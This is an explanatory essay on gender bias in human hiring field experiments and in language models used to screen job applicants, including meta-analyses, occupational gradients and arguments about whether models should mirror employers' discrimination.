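# Whether language models should reproduce human hiring discrimination

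## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and some employers now use these models to read job applications. Suppose an employer gives a model two CVs for one accounting job and asks which applicant to invite for an interview. The CVs list the same degrees, past jobs and dates, but one has a woman's name at the top and the other has a man's. Over thousands of such pairs, the model's choices will either split evenly or favour one sex. Researchers who sent fictitious applications to human employers found that they favour men in some occupations and women in others. Should a model do the same?

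*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested models on nearly this exact choice. The study took 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked several mid-sized open models to recommend either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", two equally qualified candidates, for each job. Ms. X received 1.4% of one model's recommendations and 87.3% of another's. The candidates differed only in title, so the difference between the models' results must come from the models and how their developers trained them.

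How much this matters in practice is harder to determine. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025, and 27% reported that their organisations used AI in recruiting. That figure includes many uses other than choosing between people, such as extracting data from CVs, scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, so the share of employers who let a language model rank applicants is presumably smaller. SHRM also did not weight the answers to match employers at large.

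The worry predates today's language models. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to score applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon knew that the scores for software development and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised those terms but could not rule out that the system would find other stand-ins for gender. The system also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017; some accounts say 2018 only because Reuters broke the story that year. The company said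 its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### How training could produce a hiring bias

Amazon's system had to learn from a file of past applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that a language model can rate candidates from a short description of the task, without any past ratings, because it draws on a vast body of general text. Any bias in its choices must therefore come from one or both of two stages of training.

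Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text. No one explicitly teaches it about hiring, but if "he" follows "the engineer said that" more often than "she" does, the model learns to predict "he". In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in OLMo, a model whose developers published its training text. They sampled documents mentioning each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. On average, the split was 25 percentage points from even, or roughly 75 to 25. When the pretrained model wrote about the same occupations, the average rose to 35 points, so the model had exaggerated the pattern in its training text.

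This is evidence about which people the model associates with a job, but not about whom it would select, because a model that associates engineering with men could still choose the woman's CV.

Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, then often on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and sometimes on tasks whose results a computer can check. This stage shapes how the model responds, including what it treats as fair or acceptable. It could weaken a stereotype, hide it, or overcorrect and create the opposite bias.

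After OLMo was trained on example answers, its average distance from an even gender split fell from 35 points to 21. After training on preferences, the distance was 25 points, but by then the model over-represented women in most occupations. Thaler and colleagues had to prompt the pretrained model with unfinished sentences and the later versions with questions, so some of the change may come from the difference in prompts.

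A hidden stereotype is harder to detect because the usual tests miss it. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a standard test whose questions lack the information needed to answer them, and it correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. But when asked to pair school subjects with "boy" or "girl", it gave most of the sciences to boys and most of the humanities to girls. All eight models in the study did much the same. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) describes a similar split for race. Training on human feedback made the stereotypes about African Americans that a model expressed openly more favorable, but didn't change those triggered by dialect alone. Both studies establish that post-training can hide a bias, but they used models that are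 now old, so they don't establish how often it does so today.

The cleanest evidence on hiring decisions comes from comparing pretrained models with their own post-trained versions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten such pairs, using CVs that state the candidate's gender. Post-training made the advantage for women about five times as large, an increase of 0.101 in log odds, or about two and a half percentage points when the choice is evenly balanced. But the pretrained models hardly responded to qualifications either, so their small gender effect may only mean that they were choosing almost at random.

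In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran a similar comparison on ten pairs of their own, using names to signal gender. They found a rise of only 1.1 points, or 0.5 without one outlying model. Both studies found a change in the same direction, but its size remains uncertain. "Reversal" is not quite the right word for the change, because the pretrained models in Wang and colleagues' data already slightly favoured women.

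Pretraining and post-training can both favour women. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the newer OLMo 3 through each stage of training, asking it to write about workers whose gender the prompt left out. The pretrained model already assumed more women than US labour statistics record in nearly all of the 84 occupations checked. Every stage of post-training then raised the odds that the model would make the worker a woman, to 3.14 times the starting odds by the end. The example answers used in post-training had a surplus of female words of only 7.7%, which is too small to account for the shift, and nobody has yet explained the rest.

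### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about bias in models are sometimes talking about different uses of them.

In screening, the use in the opening case, a model reads applications and decides who goes forward or advises on the decision. The applicant takes no part in the exchange with the model. Gaebler and colleagues built a small screener by giving models the CVs and interview transcripts of applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and asking for a score from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

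When a model recommends jobs or pay, a worker has usually asked which openings suit her or what salary to request. The model rejects nobody, but a woman who never hears about an engineering job will not apply for it, and a low salary suggestion can cost her money even if no employer discriminates.

A model writing CVs doesn't choose between candidates, but bias can still enter through the wording, the achievements it puts first, or the details it invents to fill a gap. A human reader or another model then reacts to the result. Writing stories about workers, like those Gadhia and colleagues collected, is a similar but not identical task.

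The remaining task is predicting what human employers would do. An economist might want a forecast of callbacks before paying for a field experiment, and a jobseeker might want an accurate estimate of her chances. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi review a growing body of research that uses models as stand-ins for survey respondents and experimental subjects. Prediction differs from the other tasks because a forecast can be checked against what employers do. If employers in some trade call men back more often, a forecast of equal callbacks is wrong. Screening decisions can't be checked this way, and a screener that acts on an accurate forecast of employers' bias puts that bias into practice. Someone can therefore want models to predict discrimination accurately but never practise it.

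Prediction and screening can overlap, as when a model is told to pick the candidate a particular employer would like best. About 2% of the advertisements in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's data stated a preferred gender, and the models mostly followed that preference.

### Measuring discrimination

Discrimination, as the word is used from here on, is the difference between the decision on an application shown as a woman's and the decision on the same application shown as a man's. Write 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. For any application *i*:

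discrimination on *i* = decision(*i*, woman) − decision(*i*, man)

This definition is causal, because it concerns the effect of changing an applicant's gender while everything else stays fixed. Comparing the men and women who actually applied could give a different result, since one group might have been better qualified. The definition also leaves open whether a difference is wrong. A policy of favouring women to make up for past bias counts as discrimination in this sense, and so does prejudice against them.

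Researchers cannot cleanly compare how a human recruiter responds to the same CV under two names, because the recruiter would notice the duplicate. They avoid this problem with an audit experiment, in which they send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a trait such as gender, and compare the average responses. An audit experiment done in writing is usually called a correspondence study. Researchers count callbacks, which are positive replies from employers, usually invitations to interview. In studies of models, a callback is the model's "yes" to advancing a candidate.

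The experiment is easier to run on a model, because it can judge each version in a separate session with no memory of the other. It can also judge them repeatedly, which matters because its answers vary from run to run and can depend on which candidate comes first. Bone and colleagues ran each comparison 20 times, ten in each order.

The gender gap in callbacks is women's callback rate minus men's, in percentage points. If 30% of the women's applications and 27% of the men's get a callback, the gap is +3. A positive gap means the employer or model favours women. Some papers subtract the other way round. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports +1.92 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model that favoured men, which becomes −1.92 on the convention used here. The gender gradient is how the gap changes as the share of women in an occupation rises. An employer or a model could have an average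 gap of zero but a steep gradient, favouring men in some jobs and women in others.

Gaps from different designs need to be compared with care. When a model must choose between Mr. X and Ms. X, every callback for one is a refusal for the other. One of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models picked Ms. X in 41% of the cases where it made a choice and Mr. X in 59%, a gap of −18 points. The same preference would produce a smaller gap if each version of the application competed against a third candidate, as in Bone and colleagues' design.

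Swapping names can also miss discrimination. If an employer deletes names and pronouns before the model sees an application, a name-swapping test will find no discrimination. Yet Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer an applicant's gender accurately from what remained, and Amazon's system had reacted to the word "women's", not to a name. A gap of zero on this test rules out only one route by which gender can affect a decision.

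A gap also doesn't show what caused it. Economists distinguish two kinds of discrimination that could. Taste-based discrimination means preferring one group for its own sake, whatever its expected performance. Statistical discrimination means judging an individual partly by beliefs, accurate or not, about the average of their group. Either could lead an employer to reject the same CV. A model may have no tastes in the ordinary sense, but its choices can still follow either pattern.

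### Four answers

What, then, should a model do with the two accounting CVs? There are four main answers.

- Mirroring: the model should reproduce the pattern of human hiring decisions, including its bias.
- Equal treatment: the model should give the same decision whichever gender an otherwise identical application shows.
- Correction: the model should deliberately favour a group to offset discrimination in the past or in the data.
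- Exclusion: the model should have no part in the decision, which people should make themselves.

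## What field experiments show about gender bias in human hiring

One of the earliest field experiments on sex discrimination in hiring took place in the Australian state of Victoria in 1986. The economists Peter Riach and Judith Rich sent 1,982 fictitious CVs to 991 job openings, and women's callback rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than men's. Galos and Coppock reanalysed the data in *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (2023) and estimated a standard error of 1.2 points. If employers had treated the sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about one experiment out of twenty.

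Eight years later, David Neumark and two colleagues had men and women make 130 job applications in person at 65 restaurants. The gap was −12.3 points, but the standard error was 8.4, so the true gap could easily have been zero. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) reports that the evidence was stronger at expensive restaurants, where women were less likely than men to get an interview and less likely to get a job offer.

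Two actors sent to apply for the same job never behave in quite the same way, so an employer may be reacting to something other than gender. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) describes how researchers switched to written applications after a well-known 2004 study of Black-sounding and white-sounding names. Written applications are also cheaper. By 2023, researchers had run more than 70 audits that varied the applicant's gender.

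Field experiments on gender bias in hiring have produced conflicting results. Galos and Coppock obtained or rebuilt the data for 57 of these experiments. Women had the higher callback rate in 37 of them, and men did in the other 20.

### Three attempts to combine the evidence

A meta-analysis pools many experiments and gives more weight to the precise ones. Three recent meta-analyses deal with gender in particular.

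Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2023), in *On the trajectory of discrimination*, cover the longest period, with 85 audits from 1976 to 2020 and 361,645 applications. They sorted jobs by whether people think of them as men's work, women's work or neither. Bias against women in male-typed and mixed jobs shrank over time until it had vanished or slightly reversed, while bias against men in female-typed jobs stayed about the same.

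Two groups, 312 scientists and 499 members of the public, also forecast these results. Both correctly expected bias against women to have fallen, but they greatly overestimated how much the audits would find. They also failed to foresee that bias against men in female-typed jobs would persist.

The average gap across Galos and Coppock's 57 audits is 1.2 points in women's favour, with a standard error of 0.4. They attach little importance to this average because its sign depends on which jobs researchers happened to test.

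Park and Oh looked only at the United States, where they found 37 correspondence studies with 243,202 applications. They took the logarithm of men's callback rate divided by women's, so a negative value means women received more callbacks. The pooled estimate was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.01. Women therefore received about 5% more callbacks than men, though the interval runs from 1% fewer to 11% more.

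All three sets of averages are small, but this may not mean that employers have mostly stopped discriminating by sex, because results vary so much between experiments that an average describes few actual jobs. Lippens and colleagues' own meta-analysis, which covers many grounds of discrimination besides gender, found no overall bias against women, and a slight advantage for them once outlying experiments were excluded. But they calculated that a new experiment's result would probably fall anywhere between women receiving 35% fewer callbacks than men and women receiving 69% more.

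### The gender gradient

Much of the variation follows a pattern, which Galos and Coppock extracted in three steps. First they calculated a separate gap for each occupation in each experiment, 298 in all. Then they looked up the share of women among workers in each occupation, using International Labour Organization figures for the same country and, where possible, the same year. Finally they fitted a straight line through the gaps:

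gap = −3.02 + 8.15 × share of women

The share runs from 0 to 1. The gender gradient is 8.15, with a standard error of 1.50, so values from about 5 to 11 are compatible with the data.

In an occupation where women hold 20% of the jobs, the formula gives a gap of −3.02 + 1.63, or about −1.4 points. At 80% women, the gap is +3.5. It is zero near 37% women (3.02 ÷ 8.15), so women have an advantage of about a point in an evenly mixed occupation. Men face a larger penalty in an occupation with no men (5.1 points) than women face in one with no women (3.0 points), and Galos and Coppock found the difference in size statistically significant.

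These gaps are modest for any one application. Suppose employers call back 20% of male applicants. If the callback rate for women is 1.4 points lower, a woman would have to send about 108 applications to get as many callbacks as a man gets from 100. If it is 3.5 points higher, a man would have to send about 118 to get as many as a woman gets from 100. A jobseeker would be unlikely to notice such a difference, but it could affect who ends up in an occupation with thousands of openings a year.

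The line also shows how an average near zero can hide bias in both directions. If a researcher sent half of her applications to an occupation with 10% women and half to one with 64%, the formula would give gaps of −2.2 and +2.2. She would report no discrimination, although employers discriminated in both occupations. The pooled average of +1.2 may likewise reflect little more than researchers' tendency to test fairly mixed jobs, since the formula gives that gap for an occupation with about 52% women.

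Opposing biases can cancel within one occupation as well, because an audit measures only the net effect:

gap = share of openings where only the woman would get a callback − share where only the man would

If one in ten employers would call back only the woman and another one in ten only the man, the gap in callback rates is zero even though a fifth of employers are discriminating.

Researchers had suspected a gradient since the first audits, but single experiments were too small to show it. Only 37 of the 57 audits covered enough occupations for Galos and Coppock to estimate a gradient within the study, and only seven of those estimates were statistically significant. The gradient in the combined data stayed between 7.5 and 8.7 when they compared only audits from the same country, year or study.

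Individual occupations still scatter widely around the line. Galos and Coppock estimate the standard deviation of that scatter at about 3.5 points, after allowing for sampling error. If the scatter follows a bell curve, as they assume, employers would favour women in about a third of the settings where women hold 20% of the jobs, and men in about one in six of the settings where women hold 80%. An occupation's share of women is therefore a fair guide to bias across many jobs together, but a poor guide to bias in a particular job.

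Galos and Coppock think that whatever kept women out of an occupation in the past probably still affects today's applicants. They don't argue that the shortage of women itself causes employers to reject women. They also resist the idea that bias against women in some occupations and against men in others is fair, because male-dominated occupations tend to pay better. They wanted to test directly whether employers favour men in higher-paid work but lacked the wage data. Park and Oh had US wage data and found that the share of women in an occupation predicted the gap, but pay, prestige and skill level did not. They had only 85 occupation-level results, so they could have missed a moderate effect of pay.

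### American employers, by occupation and race

Those 85 results come from 23 of Park and Oh's 37 studies. The table shows a selection, converted so that a figure above 1 favours women. The last column gives each occupation's weight in the pooled estimate. The weight depends mainly on how much data there is for that occupation.

| Occupation | Women's callback rate ÷ men's | 95% interval | Weight |
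|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2.14 | 1.49 to 3.06 | 1.5% |
| Administrative | 1.36 | 1.14 to 1.65 | 4.4% |
| Customer service | 1.14 | 1.03 to 1.27 | 8.1% |
| Retail | 1.08 | 1.02 to 1.15 | 11.0% |
| Information technology | 1.05 | 0.92 to 1.21 | 6.6% |
| Accounting | 1.01 | 0.92 to 1.11 | 9.1% |
| Maintenance | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.16 | 1.6% |
| Engineer | 0.63 | 0.34 to 1.19 | 0.5% |
| Lawyer | 0.57 | 0.25 to 1.32 | 0.3% |

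As the gradient would suggest, nursing is at one end of the table and engineering and law are at the other. But the evidence is much better at the top than at the bottom. Employers favoured women in every occupation with a statistically significant result. The estimates for engineers and lawyers suggest that women get around 40% fewer callbacks, but both intervals include zero bias, and the figure for lawyers appears to rest on a single experiment. American researchers have sent huge numbers of applications to shops and sales offices and very few to engineering firms. The American audits therefore can't establish much either way about the jobs people usually have in mind when they worry about discrimination against women.

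For the accounting job in the opening example, the best American estimate is that employers treat the two applicants almost identically.

Park and Oh also split the applications by race, using 66,145 from apparently White applicants and 34,328 from apparently Black ones. As the share of women in an occupation rose, White women gained an advantage over White men, but Black women gained no clear advantage over Black men. The two patterns differed in a formal test, but Park and Oh urge caution because the estimates for Black applicants in individual occupations were imprecise.

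Galos and Coppock's international data point the other way. Their estimated gradient is 9.1 for minority applicants and 5.7 for majority applicants, a difference well within the margin of error. But their minority category is very mixed. It includes Black applicants in the United States and applicants of Moroccan descent in the Netherlands, and there is no strong reason to expect employers to stereotype women in both groups the same way. Park and Oh's result is more relevant to Black American women, but it needs replication.

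### Has bias against women in male-dominated jobs disappeared?

Schaerer and colleagues found that hiring bias against women in mostly male jobs had disappeared, and perhaps slightly reversed. Galos and Coppock's fitted line predicts that women get fewer callbacks than men wherever they hold less than 37% of the jobs. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities.

The gradient can stay positive even after bias against women disappears. Suppose the gap in an all-male occupation rose over the decades from −3 to 0 while the gap in an all-female one stayed at +5. The gradient would fall from 8 to 5 but remain positive, even though there would be no bias against women at any gender mix. Galos and Coppock's comparison of audits from the same year can't rule this out, because it allows the average gap to differ between years but assumes the same gradient throughout.

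The expected effect is also small in many jobs that people think of as male, because a fair number of women work in them. When 30% of workers are women, the line gives a gap of only −0.6 points. If employers call back about a fifth of applicants, a study would need some 70,000 applications to reduce the standard error to half that gap. A category full of such jobs would usually look unbiased even if the line were exactly right.

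Individual audits from recent years have produced conflicting results. Mladen Adamovic of King's College London led one that sent out thousands of CVs. In male-dominated occupations, men received around 50% more callbacks than women, according to HRreview's *What discrimination do male applicants face?* That is a large bias for an audit published in 2022. The university headlined its own announcement *Gender stereotypes lead recruiters to discriminate against men* (2022), so news stories can cite the same experiment as evidence of bias against either sex.

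PsyPost's *Swedish study suggests hiring discrimination is primarily a problem for men* (2021) reports that researchers pooled three earlier experiments in Sweden, totaling 3,200 applications across 15 occupations. They found bias against men in female-dominated jobs such as childcare and cleaning, but none against women in male-dominated jobs such as truck driving and IT development. If the applications were spread evenly, the four male-dominated occupations had only about 850 between them, which is probably too few to detect a bias against women of two or three percentage points.

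A more recent experiment in Ecuador fits the pattern in female-dominated jobs. In *Exploring Gender Discrimination*, Zanoni, Duryea and Paredes (2025) had 392 recruiters evaluate equally qualified men and women, and the recruiters preferred the women by 10%. The preference arose mainly in roles that women traditionally hold, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's version of the paper. But the recruiters knew they were in a study, so they may have been more careful than they would be at work.

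The trend itself is also in some doubt. Lippens and colleagues found that women received 14% more callbacks than men in experiments that ended between 2002 and 2010, and almost exactly as many as men in those that ended between 2011 and 2020. If anything, employers' overall preference for women shrank, although the change was no longer significant without outliers. Park and Oh found no trend in the United States, where most of the experiments took place after 2010. Schaerer and colleagues' data go back to the 1970s, so the decline they found could have happened largely before the other two series begin. Researchers may also simply have tested different jobs in different decades.

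The evidence that bias varies with an occupation's gender mix is therefore stronger than the evidence for any claim about male-dominated jobs. Employers still favour women in female-dominated jobs. In male-dominated jobs, the average bias against women today could be zero or a few points, and it probably differs a lot between occupations.

### Differences between firms

Occupation is only part of the explanation, because employers hiring for similar jobs also differ. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Most audits send an employer one or two applications, which is too few to tell whether a rejection reflects the firm's bias or chance. Kline and colleagues sent each company hundreds, at different branches and times.

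Across all firms, the average gender gap was close to zero. Park and Oh calculate a log ratio of 0.00 from the same data, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.02, the most precise result in their collection. But the gap varied between firms, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points after Kline and colleagues removed the variation due to chance. If firms' gaps follow a bell curve around zero, about a third of firms have a gap of more than 2.7 points in favor of either men or women.

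A firm's industry explained about half of this variation. Some of that presumably reflects the same gradient, since a clothing chain and a car-parts chain employ different proportions of women. The other half was variation among firms in the same industry. Two shops on the same street advertising similar jobs may favour different sexes, and an applicant has no way of knowing which sex each one favours.

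### Mothers

Comparing all women with all men can also hide a penalty that affects only some women. Correll, Benard and Paik (2007), in *Getting a Job: Is There a Motherhood Penalty?*, sent 1,276 applications to 638 employers in a large city in the north-eastern United States. Each employer received two applications from equally qualified people of the same sex, one of whom was a parent. The parent's CV indicated this indirectly, for instance by listing a post in a parent-teacher association.

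Employers called back 6.6% of the childless women and 3.1% of the mothers. They called back 5.1% of the fathers and 2.7% of the childless men, although that difference could be due to chance. Overall, women received callbacks at a slightly higher rate than men, entirely because of the women without children. Park and Oh's meta-analysis uses this overall result, which doesn't separate parents from non-parents.

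The callback rates were low, so the comparison between mothers and other women rests on about thirty positive replies. Lippens and colleagues pooled the later experiments on motherhood and found no overall evidence of discrimination against mothers. Their finding counts against treating a penalty of one half as typical, though it doesn't show that the original result was wrong for its time and place.

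An employer may also suspect that a young woman will have children, even if her CV doesn't mention any. This suspicion would lower callbacks for women in general, and it would appear in a name-swapping audit as ordinary gender bias.

### Professors judging scientists

Two of the most cited experiments on sex bias are vignette experiments, not audits. Participants judge a description of a candidate and know that someone is collecting their answers. Both experiments tested American science faculty, and their conclusions were opposite.

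Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012) gave 127 professors of biology, physics and chemistry an application for a laboratory manager job, with either John or Jennifer as the applicant's name. The professors rated John as more competent and more worth hiring, and on average they offered him $30,238 a year, compared with $26,508 for Jennifer. Female professors marked Jennifer down as much as male professors did (*Gender Bias when Hiring Scientists*, The Scientist), so the bias can't have come from people preferring their own sex.

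Williams and Ceci (2015) asked 873 faculty members in biology, engineering, economics and psychology to rank candidates for an assistant professorship. Two of the candidates, a man and a woman, were equally outstanding, and a third was slightly weaker. The professors ranked the woman first about twice as often as the man, except for male economists, who showed no preference.

The difference may be partly due to the candidates. Moss-Racusin and colleagues deliberately made their applicant promising but not exceptional, so the professors could fill gaps in the record with stereotypes. Williams and Ceci's candidates were so strong that there was little reason to doubt their ability. The jobs also differed. Universities have spent years trying to appoint more female professors, but few have made a comparable effort for laboratory managers.

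The format may also explain the result, because a professor who sees a man and a woman side by side can easily guess what the study is about and give the socially acceptable answer. Williams and Ceci anticipated this objection and ran a version in which each professor rated only one candidate, and the professors still rated women higher.

*More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring* (Jussim, 2025) collects the experiments on academic hiring and argues that far more of them find bias against men than against women, and that these are the better studies. If that is right, academic science is an exception to the gradient, since some of these fields have few women. Galos and Coppock allow for such exceptions where efforts to change the gender balance are strong enough, and they recommend that researchers look for them. But Jussim's argument concerns one small and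 unusual labour market, and it rests partly on a count of studies, which doesn't measure how large the bias is.

Vignette experiments are less trustworthy than audits for measuring the size of a bias, because participants don't have to work with the person they choose. Galos and Coppock cite research on political corruption in which survey experiments overstated the effects found in the field about tenfold. But their provisional analysis of vignette experiments on hiring also found a positive gender gradient, so the occupational pattern isn't limited to audits.

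### What callbacks leave out

No audit can observe a hire, because the applicants don't exist. An employer might invite equal numbers of men and women to meet a target, then judge them differently at the interview. Park and Oh mention research that followed applicants to the job offer and found considerably more discrimination than callbacks alone showed. That research concerned race, so the equivalent figure for gender is unknown.

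Fictitious applicants also have to be strangers to the employer, so audits mostly cover entry-level jobs and rarely promotion. Galos and Coppock expect the gradient to apply within occupations too, so that women would face more bias when applying for senior posts held mostly by men. They cite one audit in which women received fewer callbacks than men when applying for a job above their current level. Their expectation is an extrapolation, and it may not hold because the pressure to appoint women is often greatest in senior posts.

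Most of the evidence comes from rich countries. Lippens and colleagues collected 306 experiments on all grounds of discrimination, of which 196 took place in Europe and 64 in North America. Galos and Coppock found only a handful of gender audits from South America, Asia and Africa. They expect a positive gradient there too, and the Ecuadorian result is consistent with this, but there are too few studies to apply the formula to India or Nigeria with much confidence.

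An audit also holds the CV constant, so it can't detect any bias that shaped the CV. If teachers steer girls away from physics, fewer women will have the degree an engineering firm requires. The firm could then treat every matched pair identically and still hire almost no women.

The hardest thing to learn from an audit is why employers behave as they do. Even a detailed CV cannot isolate taste-based discrimination, because no CV covers everything. An employer can still use an applicant's sex to guess at their commitment, physical strength or likelihood of leaving. Economists once hoped that a detailed CV would rule out such guesses, reasoning that an employer who already knows an applicant's qualifications has no need to rely on group averages.

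Experiments that ask people about their beliefs can better identify the reasons for bias, though they are less realistic than audits. *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* summarises work by Coffman and colleagues (2021), who traced a bias against women to the belief that women perform worse on average, which is statistical discrimination. In Ecuador, by contrast, recruiters rated men and women as about equally productive but still preferred the women. Zanoni and colleagues suggest that the recruiters were responding to social norms in favour of gender equality. This explanation is odd because the preference appeared mainly in jobs women already held. A sense that certain work suits women would fit the result at least as well.

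## The case for reproducing human judgements

The field experiments found that employers favour men slightly in mostly male occupations and women in mostly female ones, and a model that mirrored employers would do the same. There are three arguments for building such a model. The first is that a simulation of employers has to include their bias to be accurate. The second is that an applicant's sex may help predict how well they would do the job. The third is that a developer who departs from what people do replaces their values with its own. The researchers whose work these arguments draw on wanted accurate simulations or a better theory of discrimination, and none of those discussed here recommends a screener that discriminates.

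### Models as simulated employers

Simulated employers could help an economist try out a field experiment before paying for it, or help a regulator decide which industries to audit first, but only if the simulation reproduces real employers' bias.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) set out the idea behind such simulations in *Out of One, Many*. They argue that a model's bias is not one uniform flaw. They studied GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had learned many different patterns of opinion, and a description of a person in the prompt could select the matching one. They use "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how accurately a model's patterns of ideas, attitudes and social context match those of real human groups. A faithful model's answers are as prejudiced or tolerant as the person it simulates.

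They tested this by writing a short first-person backstory for each participant in a real survey, with details such as race, age and party, and letting GPT-3 answer in that person's place. The text GPT-3 learned from over-represents some kinds of people, but the backstories came from a nationally representative sample, which restored the right mix. The equivalent for hiring would be:

forecast callback rate = sum, over all types of employer, of (that type's share of employers × the model's callback rate for that type)

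Running this once with a woman's name on the application and once with a man's would give a forecast of the gender gap.

In the 2016 survey, GPT-3 matched the respondent's own choice for president 87% of the time. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, it did so 62% of the time in 2016 and 53% in 2020, barely better than chance. All of these tests concerned American politics, and Argyle and colleagues say that researchers must establish fidelity separately for each subject. The results are therefore little evidence of how well GPT-3 would reproduce employers' judgements.

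*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, including some on discrimination in the labour market. For each of 1,261 findings, GPT-4o read a description of the experiment and chose between the true result, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time. Random guessing would score 33%, but guessing without ever choosing "no relationship" would score about half if most published findings report an effect, as seems likely.

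Some of the answers may also have come from memory. Chen and colleagues are reassured that accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended, but this check is weak because economics papers often circulate as drafts for years before publication. The results were also less even than the average suggests, since the model was almost always right about 71% of the findings and almost always wrong about 18%. On ethnicity, the model did better with findings that were positive in tone in most versions of the test. That is a bad sign for using it to forecast audits, many of which report unequal treatment. There was no clear equivalent for gender.

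Chen and colleagues asked only for the direction of each effect, but a useful forecast of a gender gap must also give its size, which is often only a point or two. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes an encouraging test of sizes, in which GPT-4's estimates of 476 effects from 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. However, the correlation would be just as high if GPT-4 had doubled every estimate, so it doesn't show that the estimated sizes were accurate.

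Models do seem to exaggerate effects in this way. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou reran 156 psychological experiments on three models. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but often made them larger than in people and found effects where the original studies had found none. If a researcher relied on a forecast gap twice the true size, their experiment would have only a quarter of the applications it needed, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

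The same simulations reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The gender gradient is an interaction because the effect of an applicant's sex depends on the occupation. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) found that versions of GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate differences of opinion between the sexes on less divisive topics, while two other models understated real differences.

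Models have done worse when researchers simply told them to act as employers. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models played human-resources managers and judged completed hiring questionnaires. None rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and two gave every candidate the same very positive verdict. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a large audit, found that real employers called back about 15% of applicants. A simulated employer that turns nobody down has no gender gap, however biased real employers are.

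A model may also match people on one trait but not on another. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, much as human employers had in field experiments. It also favoured men, whereas Kline, Rose and Walters found a gender gap near zero at large American companies. The match on race did not last, because the racial bias reversed in later generations of models.

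Both of these studies asked models to make their own decisions, not to predict what employers would do. A model that screens fairly can still forecast accurately, but it can make a simulation inaccurate if it stays fair when playing someone else. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) notes that models are sometimes less selfish than people and fairer to outsiders, and asks whether we want "perfect mimesis or idealized behavior". Forecasting requires mimesis, so the argument from simulation is sound on this point. However, the models in these tests were not accurate enough to replace an audit, and most of them are now old.

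### Group averages as information

The next argument comes from the economic theory of statistical discrimination. An employer can't observe how good an applicant will be at the job, only a signal of it, such as a CV or a test score, which is partly luck. Someone with an unusually high score has probably had some good luck, so the best estimate of their quality lies between the score and the average for people like them:

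expected quality = r × signal + (1 − r) × group mean

Here r is the signal's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. The employer can judge an applicant by the score alone if r is 1, but has only the applicant's group to judge by if r is 0.

Suppose the two accountants from the opening example both score 70, and the employer believes that male applicants average 60 and female applicants 56. (The numbers are invented.) With a reliability of 0.6, the estimates are:

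- man: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66.0
- woman: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 56 = 64.4

If the employer interviews everyone with an estimate of at least 65, the man gets an interview and the woman doesn't. She needed a score of 71 to reach that cutoff, while he needed only 68.3. If the reliability were 0.9, his estimate would be 69.0 and hers 68.6, and both would get an interview.

The employer in this example does not dislike women. If the employer's beliefs about the group averages are correct, the rule makes the best use of the available information, so some economists call it "efficient discrimination". On this view, a model that ignored sex would choose slightly worse employees. But the difference between the two estimates is always (1 − r) times the gap in group means, so it shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4 when the signal improved, and an employer who can set a good work test gains little from using group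 averages.

Even if one accepts all this, it doesn't follow that a model should copy human callbacks. Callbacks don't measure how well people do the job, and a model trained on them would learn from employers' dislikes as well as their beliefs. To apply the formula properly, a developer would need data on job performance, which employers have only for the people they hired.

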